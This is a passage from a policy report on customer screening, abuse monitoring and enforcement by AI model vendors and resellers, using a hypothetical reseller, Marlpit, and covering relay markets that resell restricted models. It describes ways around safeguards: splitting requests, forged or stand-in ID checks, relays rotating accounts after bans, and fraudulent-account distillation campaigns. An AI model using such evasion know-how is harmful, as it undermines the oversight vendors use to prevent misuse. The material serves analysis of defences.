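Egan and Heim's proposal relies heavily on the claim that few customers would be affected. They proposed starting the threshold at about the level of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. A customer placing an order of that size normally negotiates with a sales team, so the provider is already in contact with it. They also expected most customers to fall far below or well above the threshold, leaving few borderline cases. They wanted to avoid the burden that KYC places on finance, where US institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022.

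Customers might split their work to avoid checks. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split theirs to stay below the limit, and Egan and Heim expected developers to do the same with training jobs. They wanted providers to share information, although competition law might restrict that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among others.

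Egan and Heim's proposal excludes requests to finished models, and much of their argument doesn't hold for those requests. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the large, identifiable customers of training services with the huge number of small, often automated requests that running models receive. Ansari thinks KYC could in principle extend to those requests, because the same companies often supply the computing power for both training and running models, but finds that nobody has worked out how this would work in practice.

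Usage volume is also a poor measure of danger. Someone seeking help with ransomware might spend less on tokens than a student revising for an exam. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether heavy use could at least reveal some kinds of misuse, such as a long automated search for software vulnerabilities. It doubts that such a search would reliably look unusual to a cloud provider, which may have many honest customers with equally heavy use.

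The objection is more convincing about anonymity than about scale. A vendor checks accounts, so a customer that sends a million requests needs no more identity checks than one that sends ten. But if the million requests come from a million different people, checking the account holder reveals very little about any of them. The number of accounts can still be a serious problem for a large aggregator such as OpenRouter, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold would initially have covered only a handful of models.

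### False alarms in 100,000 accounts

To illustrate the cost of screening, suppose a vendor has 100,000 accounts and should refuse 100 of them. An automated check costs $1 per account and flags 90% of those 100 accounts and 1% of the rest. A reviewer who costs $40 an hour spends 20 minutes on each flagged account and always decides correctly. These figures are all invented, and the assumption that the reviewer makes no mistakes is optimistic.

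The table also shows what happens if the false-alarm rate is 5%, and if the vendor checks only the 10,000 riskiest-looking accounts, assuming these include 60 of the 100 bad ones.

| | Everyone, 1% false alarms | Everyone, 5% false alarms | Riskiest 10,000, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad accounts caught | 90 | 90 | 54 |
| Bad accounts missed | 10 | 10 | 46 |
| Honest customers flagged | 999 | 4,995 | 99 |
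| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 2% | 35% |
| Hours of review | 363 | 1,695 | 51 |
| Total cost | $114,520 | $167,800 | $12,040 |
| Cost per bad account caught | $1,272 | $1,864 | $223 |

A check that flags only 1% of honest customers still produces 11 false alarms for every bad account it catches, because honest customers are much more common. Checking only the riskiest accounts cuts the cost by almost 90% but misses 46 bad accounts instead of 10. A vendor might accept those extra misses if its main worry is unpaid bills rather than biological weapons.

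At the same rates, Marlpit would get about four false alarms from its 400 customers and pay less than $500. Its main difficulty would be handling individual cases rather than the volume. Its operations manager would have to decide, perhaps for the first time, whether a foreign company document was genuine, and tracing owners could take far longer than the 20 minutes assumed here.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

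In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Trump's order of January 2021 followed the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders linked to Russia broke into government networks. Biden's order of October 2023 added requirements covering foreign resellers and the training of large AI models.

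AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces a rule that would have required each provider to have a written customer identification programme suited to its size and risks. The provider would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and the names of a company's beneficial owners. It could have verified these through documents or by other means. It would also have had to decide in advance what to do when verification failed, such as refusing the account or restricting it while inquiries continued, and to keep records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

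Although the rule was aimed at foreigners, providers would have had to question Americans too, because they could treat an account as exempt only after establishing that the customer and all of its beneficial owners were US persons.

The duties on resellers would have gone further than ordinary pass-down terms by making US providers partly responsible for how well their foreign resellers identified their customers. A provider would have had to ensure that every foreign reseller ran its own identification programme, and to certify those programmes to Commerce each year. If it had evidence that a reseller was not running one, it would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

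US resellers counted as providers, but a company that only resold another's service could adopt its supplier's programme by agreement. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2024) advised small resellers to consider this.

A provider could also apply for an exemption by running a programme to detect and deter abuse. The provider would have to look for and respond to warning signs, such as suspicious identity evidence or unusual account activity. Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and took part in a consortium that shared tools with smaller companies. An exempt provider would still have had to report foreign customers that trained certain large AI models. Some commenters opposed any exemptions, while others doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers.

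The proposed rule would probably not have covered most of Marlpit's business. It applied to services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", such as rented servers, whereas Marlpit's customers send prompts to a model that Marlpit or a developer has chosen. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* interprets the rule as also covering companies that route requests to AI models, but VOVE ID sells identity checks and would gain customers if that interpretation were right.

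Commerce does not appear to have finalised the proposal. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of 2024 and thought complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to stop them. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the reseller and AI-training duties. AGORA still listed the rule as proposed in a copy collected that March, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no final rule for it, and VOVE ID was still waiting for one in 2026. Commerce's data-centre rule of November 2026 is part of a separate rulemaking. Companies that screen customers today therefore do so under other laws, their contracts or their own policies.

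### Privacy, identity theft and exclusion

BlueDot Impact notes that people use AI as a therapist or close friend, and that ID checks could harm them in many ways by linking what they reveal to a verified identity. It adds that these conversations seldom require a model's most dangerous capabilities. A vendor could therefore allow ordinary chat without ID and require it only for requests such as advanced help with hacking tools. This would protect most users' privacy, but security researchers who need such help would still have to give up their anonymity.

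The objection also has a legal version. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites criticism that KYC for cloud companies conflicts with privacy law. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied to similar concerns in 2024 that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by exceptions. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only identity and billing data, so providers never have to look at what customers are doing. That works for large training jobs, but a vendor trying to spot one dangerous request among millions cannot promise to leave customers' activity unread.

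Collecting passports also creates a target for theft. Anthropic leaves the images on Persona's systems, encrypts the data in transit and in storage, and promises not to train models on it. Leaving the images with Persona reduces the number of copies, but one company may then hold documents for the users of many services. ID Tech Wire reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about this concentration of identity data with vendors. Anthropic's contract also allows Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention, which goes beyond confirming a user's identity.

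A badly explained identity check can lead customers to expose their ID documents without any hack. In *[Help] “Organization could not be verified”*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer described trying a passport, a driving licence and a national ID without success, then emailing a picture of the passport to OpenAI's support address. Another message warned people not to send ID to support, because Persona handled the process. Marlpit's customers might similarly email their passports to the operations manager, whose inbox is not a suitable place to store them.

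The same customer reported paying $200 and getting no reply. One complaint is not enough to tell how often checks fail, but it shows that the customer bears the loss when they do. Under OpenAI's current policy, nobody can manually override a result, although some applicants may be able to retry or appeal, and those who fail keep their existing access. This limits the harm to someone who wanted a new feature, but does little for a firm whose product depends on a model it can no longer obtain. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who still cannot pass.

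Some people may be unable to pass at all. Both companies refuse digital IDs, and OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries and territories. In another forum post, *Organization Verification Policy*, a customer asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify someone living outside Russia. Passports are an imperfect way to enforce regional rules because they show nationality, while the rules may concern residence or ownership. A Russian developer who has lived in Lisbon for ten years could fail the check, while the Irish firm in the ownership example could pass by having an Irish director complete it.

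## Detecting misuse and cutting off access

Someone asks the pharmacy chatbot for code that encrypts a hospital's shared drives and deletes the backups. The request goes through the chatbot firm and Marlpit to the developer of the closed model. Any of the three companies could notice it, but none has all the information it needs to deal with the sender.

### From the log to a human reviewer

Marlpit first has to decide what to record. It needs some metadata for billing, such as the time, the customer and the number of tokens. Metadata may also reveal a stolen key if a customer's traffic suddenly triples, but a request for ransomware and a question about dosage look much the same in metadata. Keeping the text would let someone check later what the user asked. Marlpit would then have to protect a store of sensitive questions, and the intruders that Dragos found at three hosting companies were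 copying this kind of data. A compromise is to keep only the text that an automated check flags, and to delete it after a few weeks.

The automated check is usually a classifier, a model that reads a prompt or reply and estimates how likely the text is to belong to a category such as malware. Marlpit doesn't have to build one, because Meta publishes the weights of a safety classifier called Llama Guard and OpenAI offers a moderation service through its API. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's guides for firms building on Claude, including one on moderating content and one on resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

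The developer can do more because it runs the model and sees traffic from all its customers. If a new jailbreak appears in one account, the developer can look for it in the others. It can also stop a reply while the model is generating it. Anthropic does this for Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that cover a narrow range of especially dangerous information. In Anthropic's tests on biology-related prompts, the added safeguards blocked every harmful reply. Marlpit's own check is the only one on the open-weight model it hosts, because a developer's classifiers don't protect that model.

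A classifier's flag is only a reason to look more closely. Suppose Marlpit's customers send 500,000 harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Reviewing those 500 false alarms at three minutes each would take 25 hours, and the operations manager has other duties too.

The reviewer also needs context. A hospital's security team might ask for the same code to test its backups, although a pharmacy chatbot would be an odd place to ask. The chatbot firm is best placed to know who the user is, and the developer is worst placed. Even a genuine tester may be breaking the rules. Stanford CRFM cited research showing that none of seven major developers with acceptable use policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption.

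### From a warning to an appeal

Once Marlpit is convinced that the request was malicious, it should check for related accounts, because a person who loses one account can open another. Marlpit can compare cards, IP addresses and unusual phrases across its own customers. Only the developer can see that the same prompt arrived through a rival reseller, but it doesn't have the card numbers. If they were willing to share the data, the two companies could link more accounts than either could alone.

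The chatbot firm can block only the user involved, while Marlpit can suspend the chatbot firm and the developer can suspend Marlpit. Anthropic lists bans on accounts or whole organisations, but also milder measures such as adding instructions to the model's prompt and removing its ability to operate a computer. Marlpit could also limit how many requests a customer sends, or withdraw one model. A warning suits a customer who may have misunderstood the policy, but it also gives a deliberate abuser a chance to change tactics. For the ransomware request, Marlpit would probably want the chatbot firm to block the user before investigating.

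Marlpit should then tell the developer, even if its contract doesn't require it to and the developer might suspend Marlpit in response. The most useful notice would include the request's ID, time and text, and what Marlpit did about it. The developer can use these details to search other accounts and improve its classifier.

Whether a vendor must report abuse to the authorities depends on the type of abuse. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they learn of it, but not to search for it. US law imposes no equivalent general duty to report a request for ransomware, but Marlpit could choose to contact the police.

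A large developer can automate much of this work. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued ones. Anthropic says these checks cover its "first-party services", so they may not cover the uploads of a vendor that reaches Claude through a cloud company.

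A suspended customer may appeal. Ideally, someone who did not make the original decision would review the appeal with access to the text of the request. At Marlpit, the operations manager would probably make both decisions. A blocked user of the pharmacy chatbot has no account with Marlpit, so they would have to appeal to the chatbot firm. If the developer has suspended Marlpit itself, only the developer can restore access.

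### What the large clouds scan and keep

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all monitor the models they host for abuse, but their policies on logging and human review differ. The table shows these policies as publicly documented in 2025. Microsoft's column covers OpenAI's models on Azure, and Google's covers its own models on Vertex AI, its platform for developers.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
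|---|---|---|---|
| What does it scan? | Prompts and replies, for harmful content and repeated violations | Prompts and replies, for harmful content and patterns of abuse | Prompts, for suspicious activity |
| What does it keep? | Classifier results, but not prompts or replies | Text needed for abuse review, for up to 30 days | Suspicious prompts, for up to 30 days |
| Who reviews it? | Nobody; the process is fully automated | Usually another AI model; authorised staff if that is not enough | Authorised staff |
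| What does the developer receive? | Possibly anonymised classifier results; no prompts or replies | OpenAI gets no access to prompts or replies | Google is the developer |
| Who can opt out? | No published opt-out | Approved customers can avoid storage and human review | Customers who pay by invoice are exempt from prompt logging; others can request an exemption |

Amazon's policy gives customers the most privacy but leaves little evidence. If a classifier flags Marlpit's account, Amazon can ask Marlpit to explain its use of Bedrock and can suspend the account if the answer is unsatisfactory. However, Amazon has no stored conversation to compare with the explanation. Microsoft and Google can look at the text, which gives them a better chance of recognising a false alarm but also lets staff read some customers' prompts.

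The opt-outs favour large, established customers. Microsoft reviews applications to change its monitoring, and Google's exemption for invoiced accounts generally helps companies that spend enough to arrange credit. This makes some sense because the cloud company knows more about these customers, but a large customer may also have thousands of end users whom the cloud company has not checked.

Google can read suspicious prompts to its own models, but Amazon does not pass such prompts to outside developers, and Microsoft does not pass them to OpenAI. An outside developer that wants to investigate therefore has to ask the customer. The Claude terms that AWS publishes require customers to answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service.

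### Small platforms that promise to keep no prompts

Several smaller companies advertise that they store less than Microsoft or Google. In their policies as of 2025, "no logs" can mean several things.

OpenRouter kept metadata but did not store prompts or replies unless the customer agreed. It sorted a small sample of prompts into categories to find out what people used models for, and recorded the categories without linking them to an account. This protected customers' privacy, but the categories could not help enforce use restrictions, because OpenRouter could learn that somebody was writing malware without learning who. OpenRouter could also reject a flagged prompt when the chosen model required moderation.

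Fireworks AI, the host in the Cursor dispute, did not log prompts or replies for open-weight models by default, though it recorded information such as token counts. Groq, which runs models on chips it designed, normally kept no text but reserved the right to store some for up to 30 days while investigating faults or suspected abuse. Customers, presumably including those planning to misuse the service, could switch that storage off.

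Venice, which sells private access to AI models and markets them as uncensored, goes furthest in limiting the records it keeps. It promised not to store prompts or replies on its servers, and kept each user's conversation history in the user's browser. It would therefore be unable to tell the police or a developer what a user had typed a month earlier.

A vendor that promises not to keep prompts can still scan them. Marlpit could run a classifier in memory, block a dangerous request, record that customer 217 had triggered the malware category, and discard the text. Five such records in a day would be a reason to suspend the customer. But if the customer appealed, Marlpit couldn't check the classifier's decisions against the prompts.

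A promise of zero data retention also covers only the company that makes it, so the text may still be in the chatbot firm's logs or the developer's. In OpenRouter's 2026 incidents, a firm further down the chain processed requests labelled "zero data retention" in ways OpenRouter did not expect.

### One key for thousands of users

Even when the developer can read a request for ransomware, it can't tell which of Marlpit's customers sent it, because they all share one API key. Because of this attribution problem, the developer must either tolerate the misuse while it investigates or cut off everyone who shares the key.

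Anthropic's terms on Bedrock let it suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that one user is breaking its rules. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but accepts no liability for profits or data lost during the suspension. It must normally give the customer 30 days to fix a serious breach before ending the contract.

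If Marlpit had agreed to the same terms, a single user could cause an outage for 400 companies. Suppose three of the chatbot's 30,000 users are malicious. Suspending Marlpit would stop them from using the developer's model through Marlpit, but it would also cut off the chatbot's other 29,997 users and 399 unrelated companies. The three could move to another service within minutes, but a pharmacy whose software depends on the chatbot couldn't switch that quickly.

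Between these extremes, the developer can block the individual request, slow down Marlpit's traffic or ask Marlpit to find the user. Blocking works well against a single obvious request but less well against someone who splits the job into 20 innocent-looking questions, because the developer has to recognise that the same person asked all 20.

Whether a developer suspends a vendor immediately will depend on how dangerous the misuse is. It may do so over help with a biological weapon but wait several days over spam. The decision probably also depends on the vendor's size. Cutting off Marlpit would do a developer little harm, whereas cutting off OpenRouter would anger millions of users and close a major sales channel. Small vendors therefore have more reason to fear suspension, even if their customers behave no worse.

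Some developers know very little about how their models are used once other companies deploy them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, said they lacked information from the companies that deploy their models about how much people use them and for what.

### Identifiers for individual users

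A vendor can help the model's developer trace misuse to individual users by attaching a code to each request that stands for the person who sent it. OpenAI's API has a field for this called a safety identifier, and Anthropic's API accepts a similar user ID. The code need not reveal the person's name. If the developer sees repeated malware requests from user 8f3a, it can block that user or report them to the vendor.

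In its 2025 documentation, OpenAI said it could delay replies to a suspicious user while it ran more checks, or block the user's identifier entirely. It warned vendors to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and said that repeated violations could still lead it to cut off a vendor's whole organisation.

Identifiers also make classifiers much more useful. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's 30,000 users each send ten harmless requests a day, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them:

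30,000 × 10 × 7 × 0.001 = 2,100 false alarms a week

Without identifiers, Marlpit has a pile of 2,100 flags from one customer and no easy way to tell whether a few people caused most of them. With identifiers, it can review only users with at least three flags. Each user sends 70 requests a week, so the average is 0.07 false alarms per user. If false alarms are independent, the chance that an innocent user gets three or more is about 0.000054:

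30,000 × 0.000054 ≈ 1.6 innocent users a week

The operations manager could handle that. The real number would be higher because false alarms are not independent. For example, a pharmacist who often asks about lethal doses may trigger the classifier every day. Even so, a few dozen people are much easier to investigate than 2,100 unconnected requests.

To make this work, the chatbot firm has to give each user a stable code and keep a private record of whom it represents. Marlpit has to pass the code on with every request and make sure no two customers use the same one. If Marlpit sends only a code for each customer, the developer can tell the pharmacy firm from the other 399 customers but can't tell its 30,000 users apart. When the developer blocks a code, the chatbot firm must find the person and stop them from signing up again, which is difficult if the chatbot doesn't require a login. The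 firm could use a code for each browser session instead, but a user can get a new one by clearing their cookies.

The way the firm creates the code affects users' privacy. OpenAI suggested hashing a username or email address, which means running it through a function that always produces the same string for the same input and is hard to reverse. But anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A random code or a hash that includes a secret key avoids this. With either method, the developer can still build up a history of what each user has asked, and in a pharmacy chatbot that history might identify the person.

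The developer also has to trust the vendor. A dishonest vendor could attach a new identifier to every request, making one heavy abuser look like a thousand casual users. The developer might notice that almost nobody returned, but it still wouldn't know who was behind the requests. Identifiers are therefore most useful with honest vendors that want to remove a few bad users. They don't help once a customer has downloaded a model.

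### What companies disclose about enforcement

Public evidence on enforcement comes mostly from developers, and until recently there was hardly any. Stanford's 2024 review of acceptable use policies drew on the first Transparency Index, from 2023. All ten developers in that index published rules on what users could and could not do, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they took action.

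Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 developers on 100 indicators in its latest edition, from December 2025. Their average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, although the indicators and the list of companies had both changed. Five of the indicators concern acceptable use policies. They cover permitted users, permitted uses, differences between regions, how the developer enforces its policy, and statistics on enforcement.

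Wan and colleagues found that every company disclosed its permitted users and uses, which gave each two points out of five. The combined scores therefore limit how many companies could have disclosed both how and how often they enforce their restrictions.

| Score on acceptable use | Companies | Points from methods, frequency and regional differences |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic | 3 of 3 |
| 80% | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer | 2 of 3 |
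| 60% | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 1 of 3 |
| 40% | Meta | 0 of 3 |

At least seven of the 13 companies did not disclose how they enforce their policies, how often they do so, or both. Meta disclosed neither. OpenAI had become less forthcoming. For the 2024 edition, it described a system of automated classifiers and human reviewers that could lead to a warning, a temporary suspension or a ban. Its 2025 disclosure mentioned little beyond the model's ability to refuse to generate an image, though OpenAI may well have kept the earlier system without describing it.

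These indicators measure openness about enforcement, so under the scoring rules a developer could earn both points by stating that it did not enforce its policy at all. The 2025 edition dropped the older indicators on whether developers justify their decisions and allow appeals.

Anthropic earned its point for statistics in the Index by reporting 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals, of which 1,000, or about 3%, succeeded. It later reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a success rate of about 11%.

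These numbers don't show that misuse rose eightfold, because one person can open hundreds of accounts and the total includes bans for being in an unsupported region as well as for harmful requests. Nor do the appeals show how many bans were mistaken, since only about 3.5% of bans were appealed and an innocent user may have switched to another model instead. Anthropic also doesn't separately count accounts that belonged to resellers or to customers with users of their own.

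None of the small vendors named so far appears to publish a comparable count of suspensions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires many online services to report on their moderation, and Anthropic publishes such a report for parts of its Claude.ai app. But the Act exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover of at most €10 million, probably including Marlpit. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a newer review by Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. The review examines whether 13 providers report policy violations, but it too covers foundation model providers, not resellers.

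### The EU's questions about monitoring

European regulators can now demand some of this information privately. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with informal compliance discussions. If those aren't enough, the office can request information, demand access to a model or impose a fine of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline.

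The AI Office sent its first requests that August. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than 30 recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes requests about preventing model theft, giving outside evaluators access and monitoring how people use models after release. The two accounts may describe separate sets of requests. The requests concern what developers do, and a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

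Marlpit would not normally receive such a request for reselling a model it did not train. But a developer might decide that it needs better information from resellers to explain its monitoring to the AI Office, and make user identifiers or regular abuse reports a condition of Marlpit's access.

The law also covers monitoring in more detail than how to respond to misuse. Stanford CRFM noted in 2024 that the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their acceptable use policies but not to enforce them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services do require action against illegal use, such as warning users, limiting functions or ending the service.

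Small vendors can also send information to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a channel where companies that build AI systems on other firms' models can report suspected violations by those firms. Marlpit's pharmacy customer could use it to complain about the model's developer, but not to appeal against a suspended API key.

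## Unauthorised resale and what it reveals about screening

Relays sell access to people whom a developer would refuse, so their trade is a rough test of vendors' checks. It is only rough because a relay may be selling a different model from the one it advertises, or access stolen from an honest customer.

The case for screening accounts depends on three premises:

1. The vendor can find out who holds an account.
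2. The account holder is the person using the model.
3. Closing the account ends that person's access.

The pharmacy chatbot already fits the second premise poorly, because 30,000 people use it through one account with Marlpit. The chatbot firm can still help Marlpit find a user who breaks the rules, whereas a relay's operator earns money by hiding its users.

### Prices, servers and payments

Qian describes the relay market as a chain of specialists, with hardly anyone running the whole chain. Some supply accounts, foreign phone numbers and ways to pay. The relay pools the accounts and sells access to them, and smaller resellers buy from the relay and sell to individuals. The buyers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists, who usually pay one yuan (about 14 US cents) for a dollar's worth of tokens. Qian puts the typical discount at 70 to 90%.

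Qian relied on desk research and informal conversations. These are good enough evidence of prices, because relays advertise them, but weaker evidence of what relays do with their customers' requests. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes roughly six tenants of a Beijing office building who spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT.

Matt Lenhard investigated the same market in July 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard traced the cheap supply to free trials, stolen credit cards, disputed card payments and companies' unprotected support chatbots. His main source was a Chinese-language forum thread. Qian also drew on public discussions among Chinese developers, so the two accounts agree partly because they use the same kind of source.

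The security company Team Cymru looked for the servers instead. News reports of its September 2026 study gave different totals. Cimpanu (2026) reported 10,000 servers in *Team Cymru unmasks shady Chinese proxy network*, while the headline of Markovic (2026), *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, gave the higher figure. Both are correct, because Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers from eight days of scanning data and its count later passed 80,000. The higher figure is the better estimate of how many servers the company had found by late September, but the lower one is the right base for its findings about the relays' software.

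Both figures count servers, not businesses. One operator can run many servers, and Qian reports that some developers set up private relays to avoid trusting a stranger with their data. The increase also does not show that the market grew eightfold in a few weeks, since a longer search would find more servers even if nobody had added any.

The crypto-tracing company Chainalysis surveyed 100 relays for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins. These are digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency. Relays also accept WeChat Pay and Alipay. Chainalysis sells compliance tools to companies that handle cryptocurrency, so it benefits if crypto looks central to the trade. Its survey suggests otherwise, because 60% of the relays did not accept it.

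The survey covers how users pay relays, not how relays pay developers or vendors. If a relay opened an account with Marlpit, Marlpit would see the relay's bank card but not the users' payments to the relay. The survey is therefore mild evidence against the second premise.

Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspected were linked to China rose in the days after US companies launched new models, but it could not confirm the cause.

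### What relay customers receive

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit. Most of the team work at CISPA, a German security research centre. They started with papers from two 2024 AI conferences and found 92 whose published code called a language model's API. The code for 21 of these sent requests to an unauthorised relay service. By searching for the same web addresses in other code, the team identified 17 relays that 187 papers had used. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the relays, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the team finished writing.

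The team tested only three of the 17 relays, choosing popular ones with a wide range of models. It sent the same questions to these relays and the official APIs for eight models, for a total of 24 combinations of relay and model.

The researchers checked for substituted models using fingerprinting, which involves sending each relay a set of chosen questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations (46%), the replies most resembled a model other than the one advertised. For example, the "GPT-5" sold by two relays looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial with models the team controlled, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false flag on average, so errors in the method probably don't explain most of the mismatches.

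Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. Cheating seems an unlikely explanation for these, and a careless operator might have connected the wrong model.

In the best-known result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions on a medical exam benchmark correctly through the official API but only about 37.00% through the relays. The fingerprint still matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three relays tested. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have used the real model but limited its reasoning, which would save money, though they could not confirm this from outside. Qian instead cites the drop as evidence of model swapping, and says the researchers audited all 17 relays.

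A newer study tested more services but gives less evidence of which models they ran. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 20 services with official answers from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It found significant differences at seven of the ten services that charged less than official prices and at two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 7% of the time. In a repeat test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of service and model had switched between suspicious and normal.

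Five of the services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At one, the researchers could confirm from the account balance that customers paid for the extra tokens. All 20 services had English websites and took cards or PayPal, and the researchers did not choose them based on whether a developer had authorised them. So the results may not apply to typical Chinese relays.

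Because of these substitutions, a count of relays overstates how many people reach the restricted models, and so how often screening fails. If a relay answers a request for GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, its customer has lost some money, but OpenAI's checks have not failed. Some people clearly do reach restricted models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the fingerprint test on all three relays.

### Testing the three premises

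In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were using the replies for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

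The White House made a similar accusation on 23 April. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" in a memo to government departments. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

Qian thinks the relay market mostly serves ordinary developers. In her view, Anthropic and the White House both misread it as a tool of a few Chinese labs, which are only a small part of it. Anthropic's own description of one relay network partly supports her. Anthropic said the network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Closing the network would have stopped the labs for a while, but it would also have cut off many people who only wanted help with their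 code.

The fraudulent accounts are strong evidence against the first premise where a vendor asks only for a phone number and a card, but not where it checks identity documents, because Anthropic published its report two months before it started asking selected users for ID. Qian reports that account suppliers can defeat ID checks with forged documents or by recruiting people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. Her evidence, which comes from informal conversations and cases from other services, shows that these methods exist but not how often they work against Anthropic.

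A recruited stand-in mainly undermines the assumption that the person who opened an account is the one using it. The document is real, the face matches it and the vendor knows who opened the account, but better document checks would not help because that person may never send a request.

Many people can share a relay's accounts. In Team Cymru's traffic data, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relay servers in one cluster over eight days in late August, about 13 addresses per server. A single address can serve a whole office, so the number of users may have been much higher.

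Seventeen relays sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received. Markovic says this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but Team Cymru could not read the requests. Coding assistants also tend to send far more text than they get back, because they resend long stretches of code with each question.

In other cases the account holder is a victim. The unprotected support chatbots that Lenhard describes belonged to legitimate companies, which paid for the tokens that relays resold. Microsoft (2026) investigated three break-ins at AI systems, including gateways that route requests to models, and warned that such systems can expose the keys to a company's model accounts. Even if a vendor screened these companies perfectly, it could still end up serving people it had never screened.

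Relays weaken the third premise more than the others. Anthropic found that when it banned one account, another took its place. The relay networks also spread requests between Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms, so no single company could cut them off. Qian estimates that suppliers can set up a replacement relay within hours. The first 10,867 servers Team Cymru found were on 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11% of them.

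Four relays closed during the CISPA study, which is slight evidence in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues did not establish why the relays closed, and their customers could have moved to any of the 13 that remained.

### Whether low prices refute screening

Defenders of screening can accept much of this and still argue that a check is worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone, because it can make unauthorised access more expensive and expose the largest operators.

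Anthropic's investigation supports the claim about large operators. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic caught the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also said it had traced requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. These are Anthropic's own conclusions about its competitors, and it did not publish the underlying records.

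Even if screening makes access expensive, relays can sell Claude for a tenth of what Anthropic charges because they have found cheap supplies, most of which have little to do with identity checks. Free credits and education discounts lower their costs, as do flat-rate subscriptions, which let a heavy user consume far more than the same money would buy through the API. Stolen cards can reduce the cost to almost nothing.

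Relays may also make money by selling their customers' conversations. Some Chinese developers told Qian's sources or wrote publicly that this is the real business and that cheap access is a way to attract customers, but nobody has verified how common the practice is. China's Ministry of State Security has warned developers about the same danger (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

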